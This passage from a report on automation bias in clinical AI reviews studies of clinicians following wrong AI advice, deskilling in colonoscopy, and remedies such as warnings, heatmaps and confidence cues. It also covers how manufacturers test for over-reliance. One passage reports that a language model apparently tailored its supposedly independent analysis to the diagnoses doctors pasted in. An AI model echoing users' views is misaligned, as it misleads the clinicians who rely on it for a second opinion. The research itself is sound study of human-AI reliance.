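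The evidence on whether clinicians rely more on an AI that seems accurate is less consistent. A warning that the system was unreliable didn't protect the clinicians reading chest X-rays, which suggests that people don't simply match their reliance to a tool's reputation. Dratsch and colleagues gave every reader ten correct suggestions to build trust, so their experiment can't show how much that trust contributed to the readers' errors. Rainey's participants used a poor model and lost little accuracy when it was wrong. They may have noticed its mistakes and discounted its advice, or they may already have been getting many of those examinations wrong, which would have left few correct answers for the AI to change.

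*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that automation bias also rises with "verification complexity", the effort it takes to confirm an output independently. The pathology readers who went wrong on hard cases fit this pattern. The aneurysm study's false alarms were plausible too. They included a harmless widening where a small artery branches off and an artery that splits and rejoins, both of which can look like aneurysms. But none of these experiments compared a plausible error with an obvious one on the same case, so they can't show how much plausibility itself matters.

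Time pressure probably makes automation bias worse, but there is little direct evidence. The doctors in Qazi's trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and both groups had the same limit, so the trial can't show whether more time would have helped. It is also unclear whether clinicians use any time AI saves to check its output. In the Swedish reader study, the average time for two radiologists to read an examination fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI. In an earlier study cited in the Swedish paper, reading times rose from 63 seconds to 72 with AI. The Swedish researchers timed only the decision to flag an image or not, and they couldn't explain why the two studies found opposite effects.

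### Better results overall

In routine care, AI support can improve results even if it misleads some clinicians. The best evidence comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

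In a trial, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign that patients benefited and that the trial wasn't merely detecting harmless disease. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

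The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93 in groups of about 53,000 women each. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but the difference was too small to establish that it was better.

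None of this rules out automation bias in MASAI, because the trial compared two ways of organising screening rather than a radiologist's decisions with and without advice. Software errors certainly gave readers opportunities to be misled. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on past Norwegian mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of the interval cancers. In MASAI, a woman whose cancer scored lower than 10 would have had one reader instead of two, and that reader would probably have known that the software had rated her as lower risk. Some readers may have missed cancers for that reason. The programme could still have found more cancers overall if gains elsewhere outweighed those losses.

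Some of the benefit may also come from how software sorts cases rather than from its influence on the reader. In another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional double reading, even though the AI could not have influenced either radiologist's initial reading.

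Sensitivity rose with AI in the MASAI trial and fell in the Swedish reader study. MASAI is the better guide to the overall effect on screening. The reader study used a set of images with far more cancers than radiologists normally see, and its participants didn't have the women's previous mammograms. They also behaved differently from radiologists at work. Even without AI, they caught more cancers and raised more false alarms than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women.

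AI has also improved detection in colonoscopy, though by less. The software draws a box around anything in the live video that looks like a polyp. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* analyses 17,604 procedures. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 29.5% of procedures with AI and 27.3% without. Most of the gain was in very small adenomas. Endoscopists found advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, about as often with AI (5.6%) as without it (5.7%). The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients that its adjustments missed could account for an overall gain this small.

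Direct evidence of harm in routine care is rarer, since patient records seldom show what a clinician thought before seeing the software's output. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* comes closest, describing 12 patients who received anticoagulants they didn't need after a false diagnosis by software. The same software was right for 91% of the patients it diagnosed with either rhythm disorder.

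ECG software can be much less reliable on a broader range of findings. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared automatic readings for 526 patients with a detailed manual analysis and found errors in more than a third. Some readings contained both a false finding and a missed one. When errors are this frequent, doctors get regular practice at correcting the software, which may make them more sceptical of it, but they also have many more chances to accept a mistake.

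### Detection rates with the AI switched off

A clinician who gets used to AI may do worse without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction so that the endoscopists could get used to the software.

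The share of patients in whom endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years.

One objection to the study is that the endoscopists may have been tired or rushed after AI was introduced. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies almost doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting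 lists. This explanation weakens the workload objection, because diagnostic procedures were partly replacing screening procedures that the study hadn't counted, but it strengthens the objection that the two groups of patients may not have been comparable.

The results for colonoscopies done with AI raise the same doubt. In the months after they got the software, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using it, down from 28.4% before. If they had only become worse at working alone, detection with AI should have stayed at least as high as before. A change in the patients or a general decline in how carefully the endoscopists searched would explain why detection was low both with and without AI, but the study can't separate these explanations.

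The drop was also uneven, and was largest at the two centres with the highest initial detection rates. Part of the drop there may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop that chance could explain. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed. In a published reply to critics, three of the researchers described the study as "hypothesis-generating".

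If the effect is real, it could distort trials of the software. The rate was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, an apparent gain of 2.9 points, but both rates are lower than the one before endoscopists began using the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the endoscopists in the comparison groups were also using it on other patients.

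A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.) They counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

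| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the software. Once the software was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than it had at the start, after adjustment.

The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after endoscopists stop using AI. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that give that idea some support. In one, endoscopists moved their eyes less when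 polyp-detection software was running. In the other, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

The Norwegian result isn't conclusive either. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. By then the seven had been in the study for almost two years on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Among the experienced endoscopists, plausible effects range from a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% increase, which overlaps with the Polish estimate. They also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little to get worse without it.

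Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so their individual abilities could account for the difference.

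Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, describes the Polish result as an example of automation bias. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses. They define automation bias as a failure of judgement at the moment a clinician defers to a wrong suggestion. They distinguish this from "skill reallocation", a gradual change in what clinicians practise and pay attention to. For example, an endoscopist who trusts the software to spot polyps might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel lining. In their view, this shift is harmless in itself but becomes unsafe if clinicians can no longer cope when the software is missing or wrong.

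Their distinction fits the evidence better. On AI-free days the Polish endoscopists had no suggestion to follow and no reason to expect a prompt, so whatever they missed was not an automation-bias error in the usual sense. The distinction also affects what a manufacturer needs to test, because a reader study that includes wrong outputs can detect automation bias in an afternoon, but not a loss of skill that develops over months of use. To detect that loss, someone has to keep measuring clinicians' unaided performance after the product is in service. Van de Sande and colleagues want healthcare organisations to audit unaided performance separately from performance with AI.

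## Do warnings, explanations, training or design reduce it?

Disclosing automation bias to clinicians protects patients only if the clinicians then handle wrong advice better. To achieve that, some researchers have just told users that the software makes mistakes, while others have changed what it shows or when it shows it.

### Warnings and accuracy statements

There is little direct evidence on warnings, and most of it comes from people who aren't clinicians. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students sorted tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. The task was easy because the answer depended on which of two cell colours was more common. A supposed AI suggested an answer for each of the 60 samples and was wrong on 10. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct,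 and the rest nothing about its accuracy. On the samples the AI got wrong, students made errors 29% of the time with no accuracy information, 20% with the "80% correct" wording and 13% with the "20% wrong" wording. The groups did about equally well on the other samples, so the warning didn't make students reject good advice.

The paper recommends telling users about the risk of error, not just about accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings wasn't statistically significant. The students who read nothing also estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the actual 17%, and still followed its wrong suggestions most often, so overrating the AI can't explain their mistakes. In a later experiment by the same researchers, a general warning about AI errors gave some protection, but warned participants still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

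*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) found no benefit from telling people to stay sceptical and review each suggestion. In four experiments, 131 people classified geometric shapes, or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, with advice that got worse partway through. Those told to be sceptical did no better than those given neutral instructions, and if anything did worse. One likely reason is that a general warning doesn't help people tell which suggestions to doubt.

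Research on clinicians is no more encouraging. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) told radiologists that their software had an area under the curve above 0.85, a respectable score on a standard measure of how well a test separates diseased from healthy patients. On four chest X-rays where the software missed a lung cancer, the five radiologists in the analysis failed to recommend a follow-up scan 2.7% of the time without the software and 33.0% with it. The accuracy figure may have helped a little, since there was no comparison group that didn't receive it, but it clearly didn't protect them from the software's errors.

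Labelling advice as coming from an AI doesn't seem to help either. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. In *But it sounded confident*, lay people received medical advice from a chatbot. Disclaimers had a modest effect on their willingness to seek a second opinion, and the effect varied a lot between scenarios.

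### Explanations

Unlike a general warning, an explanation could show the clinician why a particular output is suspect. The main test of this idea is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

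According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with it, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI cases used predictions from a standard model, and the other three used predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

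About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician could in principle have seen that the model was relying on the wrong thing.

Without AI, clinicians made the right judgement 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The AI changed that figure by the following number of percentage points:

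| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they might have slightly increased the harm or removed more than half of it. Even with heatmaps, clinicians did clearly worse with the biased model than with no AI.

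A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how. The clinician has to work out that highlighted bones mean the output is a guess based on the patient's age, and many probably don't try. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely analyse each explanation and may instead treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

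Later studies of explanations have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations wasn't statistically significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a larger gain. Among 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7% with explanations, although accuracy fell for 20 of them.

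Written explanations from language models may help more than heatmaps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases with no advice or with a model's standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was highest with step-by-step reasoning, 7.2% higher than with the standard answer and 9.7% higher than with the list.

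These are gains in overall accuracy, so they don't show that clinicians got better at rejecting wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning might expose a false step, or it might make both right and wrong answers more persuasive. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate the answers were. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found a considerable benefit from annotated images, but all the advice in that experiment was correct.

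### Case-specific signals

Another approach is to tell the clinician how likely each output is to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to set realistic expectations, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

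According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the traffic light was based on confidence ratings for the recommendation from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1). The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

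Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). This result is the best evidence so far that a change to the product can reduce the harm from wrong advice. The benefit could be small, since the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

The trial's abstract gives only the overall difference across all six cases, not a separate result for the three error-free ones, so it's unclear whether the cues also made physicians distrust good advice. The gain on the flawed cases was about 15 points if scores on the error-free cases didn't change, but about 20 if physicians lost 5 points on the error-free cases because they distrusted sound recommendations. A hospital would want to know which happened, because in practice far fewer than half of a good product's recommendations contain serious errors.

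The trial also can't show which cue worked, because everyone in the treatment group saw both. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because accuracy statements have had little effect elsewhere. But it may work less well on real errors than on planted ones. GPT-5.1 may well detect an error that researchers have added to an answer. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistake, and the other two models might make the same one.

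The way software displays its confidence also affects clinicians' decisions. In the veterinary study by Fogliato and colleagues, the AI showed a confidence percentage for every possible finding and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw this output from the start reported 20% of the findings that the AI scored at 55% to 59%, but 48% of those it scored at 60% to 65%. A difference of a few points in confidence can't justify a jump that large, so the radiologists were probably responding to the triangle more than the number. A manufacturer that sets such a threshold therefore influences which findings clinicians report.

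### Changing the workflow

Asking clinicians to record their own opinion first makes them less likely to adopt the AI's errors, but also less likely to accept its corrections. In the veterinary study, the radiologists who judged first did slightly better than the others when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%, on the findings with the most reliable reference diagnosis). Across all findings the two groups were about equally accurate. Judging first took no more time on average, but those who did it found the AI less useful.

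*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found that pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right. They seem to have anchored on the opinion they had already recorded. Automation bias in its purest form occurred in only about 7% of cases.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start of each case or only after answering it themselves. Average scores were 85% for those who saw the AI first and 82% for those who saw it second, a difference that chance could explain. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). Answering first added 57 seconds to a case of about ten and a half minutes, which was not statistically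 significant. When the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

The researchers planted no errors, so the trial shows the drawbacks of judging first but not how well it protects against errors. They also saw signs that the model was adapting its supposedly independent analysis to the answers doctors had pasted in. A product that receives the clinician's opinion before producing its analysis may repeat the clinician's mistakes.

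In an online experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 lay participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. When the AI was wrong, participants identified the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% when they saw the suggestion immediately, and 27% when they had to answer, click or wait first. Adding the AI's confidence to the immediate explanation made no significant difference.

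The forced checks therefore undid nearly half the damage, but overall accuracy was almost the same with them (57%) as without (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that forced checks lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Clinicians might resent a delay even more, since a 30-second wait would more than double the time radiologists in the Swedish reader study spent on each mammogram. *Who Does What?* also cites work suggesting that forced checks can make automation bias worse or contribute to alert fatigue.

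Some design changes reduce the clinician's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated annotations and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. If a clinician can accept a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the manufacturer has given the clinician a reason to accept it.

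Bernstein and colleagues tested two other changes. When the software drew a box around suspicious areas, the share of cancers that radiologists missed after a false "normal" result fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though those X-rays had no box because the software had called them normal. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images left the radiologists with more energy to search the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, and each percentage comes from only 20 readings, so practice or chance could also explain the drop.

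The other change was to tell radiologists that nobody would save the AI's result. When the software wrongly called an X-ray abnormal, they then recommended an unnecessary scan 80.5% of the time, compared with 86.0% when they believed the result would stay on file. They may have been less willing to contradict the AI when its result would be kept. Deleting the result would remove that pressure, but it would also remove evidence a hospital needs to investigate a mistake.

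Software can also withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong. In a follow-up to their heatmap study, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. On the conditions where the AI's prediction was doubtful, the results were:

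| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have read the message as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean that. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

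This was also close to a best case for the method. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so they withheld every wrong one, and only about 11% of the predictions they withheld were right. A real product would have to rely on an estimate of its own uncertainty, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more right ones.

### Training

The existing trials show that training doesn't eliminate automation bias, but they don't show whether training reduces it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered the trained doctors' scores, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The 2026 trial also lacked an untrained group, because every participant needed at least ten hours of training to enrol.

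*Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* found that a ten-minute tutorial improved radiology residents' performance when they used a language model to interpret brain scans. Afterwards, nearly all of their queries were specific instructions. This shows that a short lesson can help clinicians get better answers, but not that it helps them reject bad ones.

Experience with real tools may teach that second skill. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, withheld predictions raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience may not explain the difference. Training could provide similar experience by letting users watch the software fail. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI make early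 mistakes followed its advice less, though they warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use it.

### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks each remedy by the strength of the evidence that it helps clinicians resist wrong advice.

| Remedy | Evidence | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific signal plus accuracy statement | Positive randomised trial in physicians, not yet repeated | Manufacturer |
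| Withholding doubtful outputs | Randomised study in clinicians, with a partial benefit and more missed treatment than without AI | Manufacturer |
| Judging first and other forced checks | Small effect in specialists, larger effect in lay people | Both |
| Warnings or accuracy statements alone | Conflicting experiments in lay people | Mainly manufacturer |
| Training | No comparison with untrained clinicians | Mainly deployer |
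| Heatmaps | Randomised study in clinicians, with no significant benefit | Manufacturer |

Heatmaps rank last because a good study tested them and they did not correct the problem. Training could rank higher if a trial included an untrained comparison group. The top two rankings are provisional because each depends on a single study that used written cases instead of real patients.

The manufacturer controls most of these remedies because it designs the screen. A hospital can't add a reliable confidence signal to a product that doesn't provide one. It can set clinicians' time and training, and it can require them to record an opinion before opening the software's output, although it needs the manufacturer's help to enforce that rule on screen.

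Disclosure may therefore help more when it reaches the people who buy and configure the software than when it appears as a warning to the clinician using it. A hospital that knows clinicians miss more cancers after a false "normal" result can have someone read the scans before the software does, whereas a radiologist who reads the same fact in a manual still has to work out which "normal" results are false.

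## What do manufacturers know about the effect on their users?

Manufacturers of clinical AI have little excuse for not knowing that automation bias exists. Specialists from Siemens Healthcare, Philips, Stryker and two other organisations wrote *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), a step-by-step guide to finding and reducing use-related risks specific to AI. Whether a manufacturer knows how strongly its own product influences clinicians depends on which tests it ran and how it analysed the results.

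### Usability engineering

Much of what a manufacturer learns about its users before sale comes from the process in IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices. The process starts with a use specification, which describes the intended users, the setting and how they will use the product. For automation bias, the most important detail is whether clinicians form their own view before they see the output. If the specification only calls the software "an aid to the physician", testers later have no defined workflow to reproduce.

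Next, in the use-related risk analysis, the manufacturer lists the users' tasks, what could go wrong in each and how severe the harm would be. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* explains that the manufacturer then compares each risk with criteria set in advance and reduces the unacceptable ones through design changes or safety information. This connects usability engineering to ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. The usability work identifies the errors users might make, and the risk-management file records whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, advises manufacturers to include over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias in this analysis.

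Automation bias can change the outcome of that analysis. A wrong output usually harms a patient only if a clinician acts on it, so the risk depends on two numbers:

wrong outputs acted on = wrong outputs × share of them that clinicians accept

Suppose software produces wrong outputs for 100 patients, and the manufacturer relies on clinicians to catch them. If clinicians accept 10% of the wrong outputs, 10 patients are affected, compared with 60 at the 60% acceptance rate in the earlier worked example. A manufacturer that lists "clinician review" as a safeguard is therefore making an assumption about automation bias, whether or not it has tested that assumption.

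During development, the manufacturer also runs formative tests, in which a few users try prototypes so that designers can fix problems. Often, the prototype never gives users wrong advice in these tests. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* describes a usability test of a prototype for the staff who run heart-lung machines. Participants could generally operate it and liked it, but the researchers acknowledge that the test didn't show how users respond to incorrect recommendations or how their reliance changes over time.

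The last step is human-factors validation, which the standard calls summative evaluation. Intended users carry out the important tasks with the finished product in realistic conditions, and the manufacturer investigates any errors. This test can show that users find, read and operate everything on the screen correctly, but it may not show whether they would reject a wrong output.

Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, trace this gap partly to the standard's focus on the user interface. In an example from its companion guidance, a user ignores a low-battery warning because the symbol isn't noticeable enough. But the user may have seen the symbol and ignored it because earlier warnings were false, and a more prominent symbol could then make things worse. Strigini and Gadala also argue that testing a single use, often the user's first, is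 unlikely to reveal automation bias, because people adapt to a device as they learn how reliable it is.

The standard's definition of "abnormal use" leaves another gap. It covers a conscious departure from normal use that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. Manufacturers must identify such use but don't have to assess or reduce its risks under the usability process. According to Strigini and Gadala, the standard suggests interviewing participants after a test to find out whether they understood the appropriate use and deliberately departed from it. A manufacturer could therefore try to classify it as abnormal use when a doctor knew the instructions said to check the patient's record but accepted the alert without checking. That would be hard to defend for most decision support, since experiments have shown that changes to the interface can reduce over-reliance.

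### Two ways to test a sepsis alert

Software that monitors hospital records and alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, can both miss many cases and raise many false alarms. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had adopted. In that evaluation, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

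The table shows what a conventional validation test of such a product might cover, and what a test of automation bias would add.

| Situation | Conventional tasks | Tasks added to test automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Alert is right | Notice the alert, open it, read the score, find the results that triggered it | Repeat over many patients, so that users get used to the alert being right |
| Alert is wrong | None | Find the real cause, such as blood loss, and decide against sepsis treatment |
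| Patient has sepsis but no alert appears | None | Recognise sepsis from the record and start treatment |
| Score is low because a blood test is missing | Find the missing-data symbol | Disregard the score and assess the patient |
| Software is off | None | Assess comparable patients unaided |

A nurse could complete every task in a conventional test and still start unnecessary treatment after each false alert. A test with false alerts may even favour a different design. A prominent alert with a one-click treatment order would probably do well in the conventional test, but it would also make a false alert easier to follow.

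Testing with patients who trigger no alert is as important as testing with false alarms. According to *MDEF-AI*, a missing alert may reassure even clinicians who know that the software misses cases. A test in which every patient triggers an alert can't detect this effect. The cases that clinicians assess without the software provide the baseline for measuring errors caused by false alarms and by missing alerts.

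At least one manufacturer of sepsis software has had official notice that users may over-rely on its product. When the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, it listed over-reliance on the device, or misinterpretation of its results, as a risk to health. It listed human-factors assessment, labelling and the device's technological characteristics as measures against that risk. It listed clinical performance testing as a measure against poor or missing input data, but not against over-reliance. How much the manufacturer knows about over-reliance therefore depends largely on whether the human-factors assessment tests how users respond to wrong scores.

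Adding a few wrong alerts to a validation test would help, but it wouldn't measure the effect precisely. Suppose 15 nurses each see one false alert and three of them act on it. The observed rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. A test of this size can show that a problem exists and let the manufacturer ask the three nurses why they followed the alert. To estimate how often nurses act on false alerts, the manufacturer needs a larger study.

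### Reader studies and clinical evaluation

A manufacturer of image-analysis software that has already run a reader study can calculate how accurate readers were when the software was wrong, without recruiting anyone else. The number of wrong outputs may be small, however.

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) illustrates what this kind of data can reveal. Clinicians assessed patients unaided, then again after reviewing a card with the AI's output, and their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. Across 800 pairs of answers, they changed from wrong to right in 99 and from right to wrong in 43, abandoning about 11% of their 398 correct first answers. Some may have had second thoughts unrelated to the AI. Sorting the 43 by whether the card was right or wrong would show how many could be automation bias, and would require no new data.

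The study also shows why a manufacturer might worry about under-reliance. The model alone was right for 71.4% of the patients, well above the clinicians' accuracy even after they had seen its output. A company that looked only at these averages could reasonably decide to make the model's advice more persuasive. To see the harm this might do, it would need separate figures for the clinicians' accuracy when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

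A manufacturer may then prepare a clinical evaluation, which brings together its own studies and published evidence on the product and similar ones. In doing so, it should come across other people's research on automation bias. For example, a company that sells mammography software would almost certainly find the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues if it searched the literature thoroughly. The company would learn from it that radiologists can follow wrong suggestions, but not how often they follow its own product's mistakes.

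### Complaints and usage logs

Once a product is on sale, complaints are a poor source of evidence about automation bias. Users can easily report a crash or a missing result, but a clinician who followed wrong advice may never find out, or may regard it as a personal mistake. When a complaint does come in, the manufacturer can close it by noting that the software worked to specification and that the clinician made the final decision. The UK regulator's *Guidance on applying human factors to medical devices* (2017), however, advises manufacturers to apply usability engineering to incidents too, so that they can learn from them and improve the design.

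Usage logs cover far more cases. Depending on the product, they can record which outputs appeared, whether the clinician accepted or overrode them, and how long the clinician spent on the screen. If acceptance rises over several months while viewing time falls, clinicians may be checking less. They may also have become faster or learned that the product is reliable.

Acceptance rates alone don't show whether clinicians were right to rely on the software, but combined with its accuracy they show the minimum share of wrong outputs that clinicians accept. If the software is right in 90% of cases and clinicians override it in 2%, they accept at least eight of every ten wrong outputs, even if every override is justified. A manufacturer that counts on clinicians as a safeguard should worry that they catch so few errors, although this figure doesn't measure automation bias.

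The calculation works only if the manufacturer knows how accurate the software is at that hospital, which usually means following up patients or having experts review a sample of cases. The manufacturer also needs access to the logs, which may stay on the hospital's own systems. Strigini and Gadala nevertheless recommend analysing device logs after sale, because effects that develop as users gain experience may not appear earlier.

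### The Mathias guide

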